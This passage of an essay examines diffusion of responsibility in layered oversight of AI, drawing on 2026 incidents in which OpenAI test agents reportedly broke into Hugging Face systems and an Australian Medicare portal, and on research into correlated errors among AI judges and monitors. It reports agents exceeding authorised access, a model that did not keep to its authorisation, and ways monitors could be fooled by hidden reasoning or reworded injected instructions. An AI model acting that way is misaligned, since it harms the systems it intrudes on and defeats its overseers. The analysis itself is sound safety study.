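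The false instruction about internet access is the best evidence of reliance in any of the incidents. Whoever wrote it presumably believed that somebody had disconnected the machines. A writer at Anthropic was probably trusting Irregular, while a writer at Irregular might have been trusting a colleague or mistaken about their own work. It would also matter whether anyone at Anthropic had meant to check the connection but decided that Irregular would have done so.

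It would have been easy to check whether the machines were online by trying to open a web page from them. This supports the third condition, because a developer with no tester to rely on would have had to set up the machines itself and might well have tried this. But people working alone also forget easy checks.

The number of companies affected adds little to the case for diffusion of responsibility. Suppose a tester has a 5% chance of leaving its machines online. If three developers each used a different tester, the chance that all three had an incident would be 1 in 8,000. If they shared a tester and its setup, the chance would be 1 in 20. Three incidents may therefore have come from one mistake, which is called a common-cause failure. Separate testers would not have made the developers safer on average. They would have raised the chance of at least one incident from 5% to 14%, but made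 it very unlikely that all three developers were affected.

### The Medicare portal

On June 18, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Most of this timeline comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November. The Guardian's reporting, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), adds two of the later steps.

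| Date | What happened | Days since the agent got in |
|---|---|---|
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 55 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff saw the email | 85 |
| September 15 | They confirmed the weakness and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 89 |
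| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and three other cyber and AI bodies had heard | 93 |
| September 22 | Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details | 96 |

The prime minister's office heard about the breach after 93 days. OpenAI didn't record the incident for the first 55 of them, most likely because nobody was watching. It found the incident only because it was reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face attack. At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. Services Australia had a duty to protect the portal, but it didn't know that OpenAI's agent was there, so it can't have been relying on OpenAI to control it.

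Diffusion of responsibility can leave tests unmonitored if researchers think the security team is monitoring them and the security team thinks the researchers are. There is no public evidence that this happened, but the gap in monitoring was wide. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

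The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach and told nobody in Australia. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected. He also said, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, that its staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Neither reason involves leaving somebody else to tell Australia. Kwon had come to apologise, and a plain error may be less embarrassing to admit than confusion about who was in charge, but his explanation is consistent with an email sent from a security team to a security inbox.

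Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the email. Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it, or he may have known and assumed that his security team would tell the Australians. Only the second would be diffusion of responsibility. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report citing the BBC, adds that Altman later admitted to "problems" with protocols. If OpenAI had no rule about who tells a government, nobody there had the duty to do it.

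The Australian government accounted for the last nine days of the delay. At first only one agency had the information, so it could not rely on anyone else to act, but it was still slow. The email arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, and staff saw it at 2:12 on Friday afternoon in what the documents call a daily sweep. A sweep at the same time on Thursday would have found it a day earlier, so the staff seem to have skipped that sweep or overlooked the email. They did not begin testing whether the weakness was real until after the weekend. Critics of layered oversight would expect an agency that alone held the information to act faster.

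Emailing a second agency would probably have helped, since that agency might have read the email on the day Services Australia missed it. Kwon similarly told the hearing that OpenAI should make sure several parts of a government hear about an incident.

HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. By then the breach was known nationwide. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, but the same article describes the agent's access as legal under current law, in which case there may have been no crime to report.

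### Layers that worked

Hugging Face's own security team caught and contained the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had also reported the break-in to law enforcement before learning who was responsible. Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI was running dangerous tests, so, like the second checker in a blinded check, it had no reason to count on OpenAI's precautions. Its investigators had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, so they might have identified the source even if OpenAI had not.

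Some of OpenAI's layers also worked. Its monitoring tools raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19. After the July 19 alert, responders stopped the ExploitGym tests and soon blocked them from running at all. The same kind of alert had led to a much weaker response three weeks earlier. The later intrusion was more serious, which may explain the difference, but the earlier case also shows that detecting a problem does not ensure that people act on it adequately.

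By October, OpenAI was monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm that went off if they used the internet in ways they shouldn't. Kwon told the hearing that this had let OpenAI alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, compared with 84 days for Medicare. This supports the view that missing monitoring caused much of the earlier delay. But OpenAI was also about to face a parliamentary inquiry, which may also have made it respond faster.

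The clearest case of oversight stopping a product came in September 2026, when Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Știrile ProTV also reported that OpenAI had postponed a launch for safety reasons, a few days after the Australian breaches became public.

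OpenAI did not release the model, even though an advisory group, executives and a board committee all have parts in a release decision. This counts against the strong claim that nobody is really in charge when several people are. It is much weaker evidence that the layers helped each other, because the reports do not establish who raised the alarm, who made the decision, or whether the board committee would have stepped in if the executives had wanted to go ahead. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure, so its staff may have been more willing to object than they would have been in May.

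Successes like this are probably more common than the public record suggests, because a company has to explain itself when its model breaks into a government website but doesn't have to announce that a reviewer fixed a test before anything went wrong.

### New rules about who must act

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack includes more layers of security. Its technical report calls for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls", and the company is adding separate barriers around its test machines. This doesn't conflict with worries about diffusion of responsibility, because a second firewall doesn't make the first less effective, although it might lead the engineers who maintain them to work less hard.

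OpenAI promised to clarify its staff's duties by defining which kinds of behaviour require escalation, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. These changes target the weaknesses that the May and June warnings exposed. They also suggest that the old rules were vague on these points, though a company may clarify its rules after an accident even when unclear rules did not cause it.

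OpenAI also now pages staff at any hour for the most serious alerts, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have made the June 27 decision harder to defend, since the responders knew that the alert was real.

The rule still depends on somebody acting, and OpenAI may page safety, security and research staff about the same alert, which could put them in a volunteer's dilemma. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. Somebody could still wrongly dismiss an alert, but a test could not continue just because everyone waited for somebody else to respond.

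Kwon said OpenAI would also now notify those affected immediately, even with incomplete information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025 and will give regular updates.

In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach, including a new AI regulator and a duty to report incidents within a set period, though the length of that period is still unclear. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which should make coming forward less risky. This could help most when several people in a company know about a breach and each would prefer that somebody else reported it.

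## What changes when some of the overseers are AI systems?

Software now does much of the monitoring at frontier developers. OpenAI's automated monitors read models' written reasoning, and staff investigate when an alert goes off. People could not do all that reading alone. Someone who spent a minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face attack would need about 29 working weeks. But because the monitors can only read what a model writes down, they would become less reliable if models did more of their reasoning without writing it out, or learned to write reasoning that looks harmless.

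A monitor and a human reviewer make two layers, but the redundancy formula may not apply to them. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of dangerous actions and the reviewer recognises 90% of those she sees. If she looked at everything, the two would catch 99%. If she looks only at what the monitor flags, they catch 81%, less than the 90% the monitor would catch if it could stop actions by itself. Her job is then to dismiss false alarms, and she will sometimes dismiss a real one, much as OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after the alert of June 27. Working harder wouldn't help her correct the monitor's misses, because she never sees them.

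### Relying on a machine

Even people who look at everything may pay less attention after a machine has checked it. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The students used the same kind of sharpening window as in Cymek's mammogram experiments. Some worked alone, while others saw marks from a robot arm that they believed had inspected the boards first. The robot only imitated an inspection, and the researchers had decided where the marks would go. The marks were perfect for the first three blocks of 80 images, but they left out 5 of the 24 defects in the last block.

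People who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of the image area, took about the same time, and reported that they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who followed the robot kept moving the window but thought less about what it uncovered. They cite an earlier study in which people using an automated assistant opened information that would have revealed an error, but missed the error and had no idea afterwards what the information was. If this explanation is right, a developer couldn't detect the problem by recording how long reviewers spend on each case or which files they open.

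The result is only suggestive. Each person had just five chances to show a difference, and the reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, which can detect only a loss. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Nobody in the experiment had a human partner, so it can't show whether people rely more on a robot than on a colleague. In an earlier experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe, people filling gift bags did equally well alone, with a person and with a robot, though those with the robot tended to report the least effort.

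Reliance on the robot may not be the whole explanation either. People working alone found about 19 defects in every block, while people who followed the robot had gone 240 images without finding anything new. An inspector who had never heard of the robot might have become just as inattentive if someone had secretly removed most of the faulty boards. Both groups also felt responsible, which fits boredom better than a weakened sense of duty.

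Whatever the cause, the pair still did well. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and its partners found 3.3 of the other five, so together they caught about 98%, compared with about 80% for people working alone. The pair missed 1.7 defects, about twice the 0.8 it would have missed if the partners had been as attentive as people working alone, but a person alone missed about 19. At the same level of inattention, the pair would do worse than one person only if the robot caught fewer than about half of the defects, and people would probably notice a robot that missed so many.

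Studies of doctors show a similar pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed research on AI in diagnosis and found that doctors' accuracy fell sharply when an AI suggestion was wrong or the AI missed a cancer. Training doctors to understand AI did not stop wrong advice from misleading them. One study looked at bowel examinations done without AI. Doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% after they had used it routinely. The study only compared results before and after, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. If AI did cause it, routine use weakened the human layer of oversight even in examinations done without AI.

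People can also rely on a machine too little. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 76% on difficult diagnoses with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Mistakes that models share

A developer could try to avoid human inattention by using several AI monitors. If each one works without seeing the others' results, the presence of other monitors can't make it less thorough. But they could still all miss the same problems, which would be a common-cause failure.

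In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes that 71 language models made on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Some agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for which company had made them. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong. An organization that buys AI overseers from two companies may therefore get systems that make many of the same mistakes.

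Shared mistakes matter most when one model marks another's work, because a model that makes the same mistake will mark it as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity to study this. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82% by chance. If their results actually match on 91%, they have covered half of the distance between chance and perfect agreement:

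(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers by 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation was justified, since an accurate judge resembles other accurate models. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. Their tests of similarity used multiple-choice questions and didn't establish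 why the mistakes converged.

Newer models seem to have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two judges who each err 8% of the time would both be wrong in about 0.6% of cases if their errors were independent, but in nearly 5% if the correlation were 0.56. The second judge would then correct fewer than half of the first one's errors, even if one correct judge were always enough to correct an error.

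Researchers often convert such correlations into an effective number of independent votes. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, this is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three models above, it comes to 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families and got 2.2. The models judged how two sentences were related, such as whether one followed from or contradicted the other, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. When all nine gave the same answer, it was still wrong 9% of the time. Some of these items may be ambiguous, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained little of the overlap.

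The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Adding overseers made the result worse on those sets because the weaker judges outvoted the best one, not because any of them tried less. A company can avoid this by letting any single monitor raise an alarm, though this produces more false alarms.

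Mixing strong and weak models makes errors more independent, but it doesn't always make the panel more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of smaller models that anyone can download. Adding five of the smaller models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the panel's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while the three models tested above reached 93.3% without the others. On 300 cases from a safety dataset, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for those three. The difference is only ten cases, but it suggests that variety may help most where the best models are unreliable.

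### A machine in place of a second radiologist

The best evidence in favour of AI overseers comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or by radiologists with AI support. The AI gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations with low or medium scores, and two read those with high scores.

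| | Two radiologists | AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years. Screening found more cancers while the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, which implies that nearly nine in ten examinations had one human reader instead of two.

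*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026), the trial's final report, is more cautious about interval cancers than Lund University's publicity. The university's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. A difference that small could easily be chance, and the results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI support to 18% more. The trial narrowly met its goal of showing that AI support was no more than 20% worse on this measure.

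AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may have saved lives, or some might never have done any harm. They all count as successes in the rise from 73.8% to 80.5%. As Sánchez points out, the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor unnecessary diagnoses.

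The radiologists in MASAI could see the AI's marks, and one might expect people to be less careful in a nonblinded check like this. The radiologists may have been, but as in the robot experiment, the AI could have found enough extra cancers to outweigh any they missed through inattention.

In another trial, Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and an AI together detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone detected about as many as two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that adding AI as a third reader to two radiologists, who couldn't see its results, also increased the number of cancers found in that trial. The trials used different software and procedures, so comparing them can't show whether hiding the results helped. England began a larger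 trial in November 2026, which is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Rare hazards without a known right answer

MASAI could measure success because further tests showed which of the recalled women had cancer, and two years of follow-up revealed many of the cancers that screening had missed. Developers usually have no such follow-up. If a monitor misses an agent that is quietly copying private data, the company's records may look as if nothing had happened. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because it reviewed old tests.

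Serious hazards are also much rarer than cancer. In the MASAI group with two radiologists, screening or follow-up found cancer in about one woman in 150. If an AI agent did something dangerous once in a million runs, a trial would need about 700 million runs to include as many cases. A large developer might have that many runs, but someone would still have to establish what happened in the runs that the monitor passed.

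Rarity makes false alarms a bigger problem too. In the MASAI trial's interim results, more than a quarter of the women whom radiologists recalled had cancer. If one run in a million were dangerous, a monitor that correctly cleared 98.5% of harmless runs, the same rate as in MASAI, would raise about 15,000 false alarms for every dangerous run. A reviewer who has dismissed thousands of alerts in a row has even less reason to expect a real one than the inspectors who had gone 240 images without finding anything new.

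The threats an AI monitor looks for can also adapt to it, whereas a tumour doesn't change its appearance because a hospital has bought new software. Someone who hides instructions on a web page can keep rewriting them until the monitor lets them through, and a capable model might learn which behaviour sets off an alarm. The monitor's past success would then be a poor guide to its future performance.

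Even without an opponent, the system being monitored changes quickly. Developers release new models every few months, but nearly five years passed between the first woman joining the MASAI trial and the publication of its final results. Software can also perform worse in use than its makers expected. Sánchez cites an independent test of a system that hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The system scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

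The final difference is in which cases each overseer sees. In MASAI, at least one radiologist looked at every examination, and the AI and the radiologists had learned to read mammograms in very different ways. Suppose the company with the shopping assistant adds a monitor that checks web pages for hidden instructions and is built on the same language model as the assistant. Wording that fools the assistant is then more likely to fool the monitor too, and the safety reviewer will see only the pages the monitor flags. A simple rule that makes the assistant ask the user before every purchase would be more annoying, but the user could still refuse a purchase prompted by hidden text that fooled both the assistant and the monitor.

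## Does naming one responsible person solve the problem, and what else helps?

If the shopping assistant has to ask before it buys anything, it is clear who decided on each purchase. A company could try to make responsibility equally clear among its own staff by naming one person to answer for each risk. Britain has required something close to this in banks since 2016, so there is some evidence on how well it works.

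### The problem of many hands

Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in different ways, so it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

After harm occurs, people usually blame whoever was at the top of the hierarchy or the organisation as a whole. Thompson argued that both responses distort the idea of responsibility. A minister may have had no way of knowing about a clerk's mistake, and blaming the whole organisation treats an official who objected the same as one who caused the harm.

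Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by asking whether that person's conduct helped to cause the outcome and whether he or she acted knowingly and freely. He notes that officials have a type of excuse for each question. In the purchasing example, the engineer might deny that he affected the outcome, since the safety reviewer would have approved the release whatever he did. The reviewer might plead ignorance, since nobody told her that his tests left out hidden text. Neither excuse is very good, because he could still have tested for hidden text and she could have asked what his tests covered.

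The main reply is that the problem is less deep than it looks. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, criticise Thompson and the philosopher Philip Pettit, who claimed to have found a "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. They think such conclusions are too quick and come mainly from the way philosophers have analysed joint action.

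The purchasing example supports them. The engineer, the reviewer and the auditor each left something undone, so each is partly to blame. But blame is harder to assign when people vote. Suppose three reviewers vote on a release, it takes two objections to stop it, and all three approve. None of them could have stopped it by changing only her own vote, so each can say that her vote made no difference. If one objection had been enough, any of them could have stopped the release, and none would have that excuse. So how easily people can escape blame depends partly on the rules they work under, which a company can change.

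### The Senior Managers Regime

The parliamentary commission on British banking wanted to take such excuses away from senior bankers, writing that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The resulting law, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, has covered banks since March 2016, insurers since December 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run it together.

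Senior managers include the chief executive and the heads of finance and operations, but also the chairs of the board and its main committees. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how the regime ties them to their duties:

- Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, a document that sets out what he or she answers for. The firm also keeps a map showing how everyone's responsibilities fit together.
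- Prescribed responsibilities are duties that the firm must give to one of its senior managers. They include its culture, its arrangements for whistleblowers and its use of outside suppliers.
- Under the duty of responsibility, senior managers must take reasonable steps to fulfil their responsibilities. A large loss does not by itself put a manager in breach. Regulators can consider the size and complexity of the firm, and whether the manager delegated work sensibly and kept an eye on it.

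Firms must certify every year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. Basic rules of conduct apply to a wider group of staff.

These devices address different parts of the slogan. Prescribed responsibilities should prevent some risks from having no owner, and the statements make it harder for managers to deny a duty afterwards. The duty of responsibility might also make managers try harder, because they know they may have to explain themselves. But the regime does not always require a single name. In April 2026 the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) added guidance on when a firm may split a prescribed responsibility between people.

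### Has it worked?

In the 2020 evaluation, 94% of the senior managers who responded and 96% of the firms thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. After important meetings, supervisors increasingly ask a bank to name the senior manager who will deal with a risk they have found.

The Prudential Regulation Authority itself advises caution about its survey, because it was asking firms about its own rules. Reid adds, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, that the 120 or so firms surveyed were less than a tenth of those the Authority regulates. A more independent survey, by the Banking Standards Board, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is encouraging, but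 the group of employees surveyed changed over those years, and banks were also under other pressures to behave better.

None of these figures measures how many risks people caught. A better test would compare banks with asset managers, which joined the regime almost four years later. If naming people prevents failures, serious failures should have become rarer at banks relative to asset managers during those years. The evaluation excluded asset managers, so it did not include this comparison.

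Enforcement figures are also hard to interpret. Between January 2016 and late 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, and its completed cases mainly concerned standards that predated the regime. Sheen, in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*, reported 34 investigations by the FCA over a similar period, with one successful action. More recent totals include many people who are not senior managers. According to AML Intelligence, the FCA had 127 open operations involving 218 individuals at the end of March 2026, and fewer than 1% of new cases were solely against individuals. The law firm Latham & Watkins cites FCA information that six of 23 cases concerned only individuals, so the two sources must be using different counts.

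Latham & Watkins also reports that regulators think the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines. They may be right, but there would be few cases whether everybody obeyed the rules or nobody enforced them. Firms' own discipline doesn't settle the matter. From 2014 to 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events for which they cut somebody's bonus or other variable pay, but the PRA could not confirm that the regime had led to more of these cuts.

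### The reforms of 2026

The regulators now want to make the regime much lighter. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) summarises the proposals they published on 22 October. Firms would no longer have to certify staff below senior level. The regulators would remove nine prescribed responsibilities but keep the duty of responsibility. Firms would keep their statements of responsibilities up to date without having to submit each new version.

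The FCA estimates that the regime costs firms £434.5 million a year and that the changes would cut this by about 53%, or £230 million. More than half of the saving, £133 million, would come from ending certification, the yearly checks on less senior staff, rather than from changing the part of the regime that names senior managers.

Some of the other changes affect overseers directly. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) lists roles for which larger firms would only have to notify the regulators of an appointment, instead of waiting for approval. They include the head of internal audit and the chairs of the board's risk and audit committees. This may matter little in practice, because the PRA had never formally rejected a candidate by the time of its evaluation. However, firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020, and some of those firms may have expected a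 refusal.

The regulators accept that lighter rules may bring more risk, according to the National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026). They also think firms have overused some catch-all senior roles. The FCA would abolish these roles, and their holders' duties would pass to other senior managers. The proposals are open for comment until 22 January 2027. In its *FCA SMCR Review* (2026), Travers Smith expects them to take effect in the second half of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary bill.

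### Scapegoats, paperwork and absent managers

Naming one person may give everybody else someone to blame. The "reasonable steps" standard offers some protection against this, and the small number of cases suggests that regulators have not been looking for people to punish. Employers may be harsher. When senior staff change jobs, their new employer must ask for references covering six years of conduct. The PRA found that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with a bad comment on a reference, and wondered whether some firms were using references in an unnecessarily punitive way. If one comment can end a career, a manager has a good reason to hide a problem, and naming her as the responsible person could make oversight worse.

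Naming one responsible person is most dangerous when that person has little power. HBOS, for example, ignored its own risk staff's warnings about bad loans. If it had named one of those staff as the owner of that risk and changed nothing else, it would probably still have ignored the warnings, and it would have had a scapegoat. A risk owner needs to be able to delay the work or pay for a repair.

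The complaint about paperwork is better supported, but mostly for certification. In the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), which summarises 58 consultation responses, large firms described making thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. Many respondents would save money if the requirement were removed, so they were not neutral. Some respondents also warned that cutting too many senior roles could leave gaps in accountability or overload the people who remained. They seem to have valued clear ownership of risks while disliking the annual forms.

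Even a useful duty can lead managers to keep records that don't help anyone manage the risk, because they may one day have to prove that they took reasonable steps. However, 97% of firms in the PRA's survey said they had built the regime into their ordinary work to at least some degree, and some gave examples such as better handovers between senior staff. A written handover takes time, but it might have helped the supervisors of HBOS, most of whom left within about a year.

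The most serious objection is that one person is a single point of failure. She may be wrong, overworked or on leave. The regime already has to allow for absences by letting somebody without approval cover a senior role for a limited time. Firms currently have 12 weeks to apply for approval, which the regulators propose to extend to 18.

Firms can plan for a responsible manager's absence more easily than for their mistakes, but other people can also look for the risks that manager answers for. The PRA holds that individual accountability does not replace the board's duty to oversee the firm. Most firms in its survey agreed that the two fit together, though a few reported some tension. Sharing a decision makes it easier to escape blame, but having several people check for faults gives the decision-maker more chances to hear about them. A company can therefore have one decision-maker and several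 checkers, as long as everybody knows what happens when the checkers disagree.

### How many objections should stop a release?

If three reviewers work independently and each objects to 60% of unsafe releases and 10% of safe ones, their combined performance depends heavily on how many objections it takes to stop a release.

| Rule | Unsafe releases caught | Safe releases blocked | Catch rate each reviewer needs to match one who catches 60% |
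|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Any one of three can stop it | 94% | 27% | 26% |
| Two of three must object | 65% | 3% | 57% |
| All three must object | 22% | 0.1% | 84% |

Under the redundancy formula, all three miss an unsafe release with probability 0.4^3, or 6.4%, which leaves a 94% chance that at least one catches it. If all three must object, the chance of catching it is 0.6^3, or 22%. The majority figure is the chance that exactly two object (3 × 0.6^2 × 0.4, or 43%) plus the chance that all three do.

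If a release is blocked only when all three reviewers object, three reviewers are much worse than one at stopping unsafe releases, even if nobody slacks off, copies a colleague or misunderstands her job. When two of the three object to a release that goes ahead and proves disastrous, the fault lies in the rule, though an investigator might call it diffusion of responsibility. A company can adopt this rule by accident if it lets any one of three executives approve a release, because an unsafe one then goes ahead unless all three refuse.

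The last column shows how far each reviewer's catch rate can fall from 60% before three reviewers catch fewer unsafe releases than one. When any reviewer can stop a release, the rate would have to fall below 26%. Under majority voting, a drop to 56% is enough, which leaves almost no room for reviewers to rely on each other. Majority voting would still block fewer safe releases than one reviewer would.

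Shared blind spots hurt majority voting too. Suppose half of unsafe releases are easy to spot and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall. If any one reviewer can stop a release, the three together now catch 83%. By majority vote they catch 59%, slightly less than one reviewer alone.

The most cautious rule is not always best. If 10 out of 100 releases are unsafe, letting any reviewer block a release catches about 3 more of the unsafe ones than majority voting does, but also blocks about 22 more of the safe ones. That is worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If only one release in 100 is unsafe, it must do more than about 84 times as much harm. The harm could easily be that great for a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon,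 but it probably isn't for an assistant that occasionally buys the wrong item.

The figures also hold only if reviewers behave the same under every rule. In practice, a reviewer who can stop a release alone may hesitate because colleagues will know who caused the delay, or she may keep quiet in the hope that another reviewer objects first, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Requiring every reviewer to write down a verdict before the release can go ahead makes it harder to wait for somebody else, although a reviewer can still write "safe" to avoid an argument.

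### Finding out how good the checkers are

A company can't choose sensibly between these rules without knowing its reviewers' catch rates. It could learn a good deal about them by recording what each reviewer finds, by name, and not just the group's conclusion. These records may also raise effort, since research on social loafing found that people tend to ease off when nobody can judge their individual work. The evidence for this effect is reasonable, but it comes more from laboratories and sports teams than from risk departments.

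Separate records also help to estimate how many faults all the reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer lists 12 faults, another lists 10, and 8 faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If her 10 faults are also two thirds of all the faults, there are 15 in total. The two lists contain 14 different faults, so there is probably about one that neither reviewer found.

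The estimate works only if the reviewers judge separately. If the second had copied the first one's list, the overlap would be almost complete and the estimate would wrongly indicate that nothing was missing. Faults that are hard for everyone to find also make the estimate too low, but it is still more useful to a board than three signatures.

Another remedy is to tell reviewers what they missed, since those who ease off often don't notice they are doing it. The experiments described earlier support this indirectly, because some checkers eased off behind a highly reliable colleague but not behind a less reliable one. Regularly showing reviewers each other's misses might therefore keep their trust at the right level. But a safety reviewer may wait months for a real failure to reveal a miss, and some misses never come to light.

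Planting known faults gives a much quicker answer. When airports screen luggage, software inserts a false image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and afterwards tells the screener that it was a test. The airport can then count how many of the false threats each screener catches. Screeners also see threats more often than they otherwise would, which may help with the boredom of looking for something that is almost never there.

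Researchers planted errors in a hospital simulation and showed how often pairs of nurses miss a wrong dose. Voluntary incident reports could hardly have shown this, because nurses can't report an error they haven't seen. Planted faults can also avoid the weakness Bunn saw in mock attacks on nuclear sites, where the guards know they are being tested. A reviewer who finds a planted fault in her ordinary work may not know it is a test until somebody tells her.

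The method is imprecise when few faults are planted. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted faults, which would make them look better than they are. Finally, the tests can include only faults that someone has thought of. If the auditor in the purchasing example had never heard of hidden text, her tests would have left it out too.

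### An allocation for one release

Suppose the company with the shopping assistant releases 40 updates a year, and 4 of them are unsafe. It could divide the work as follows.

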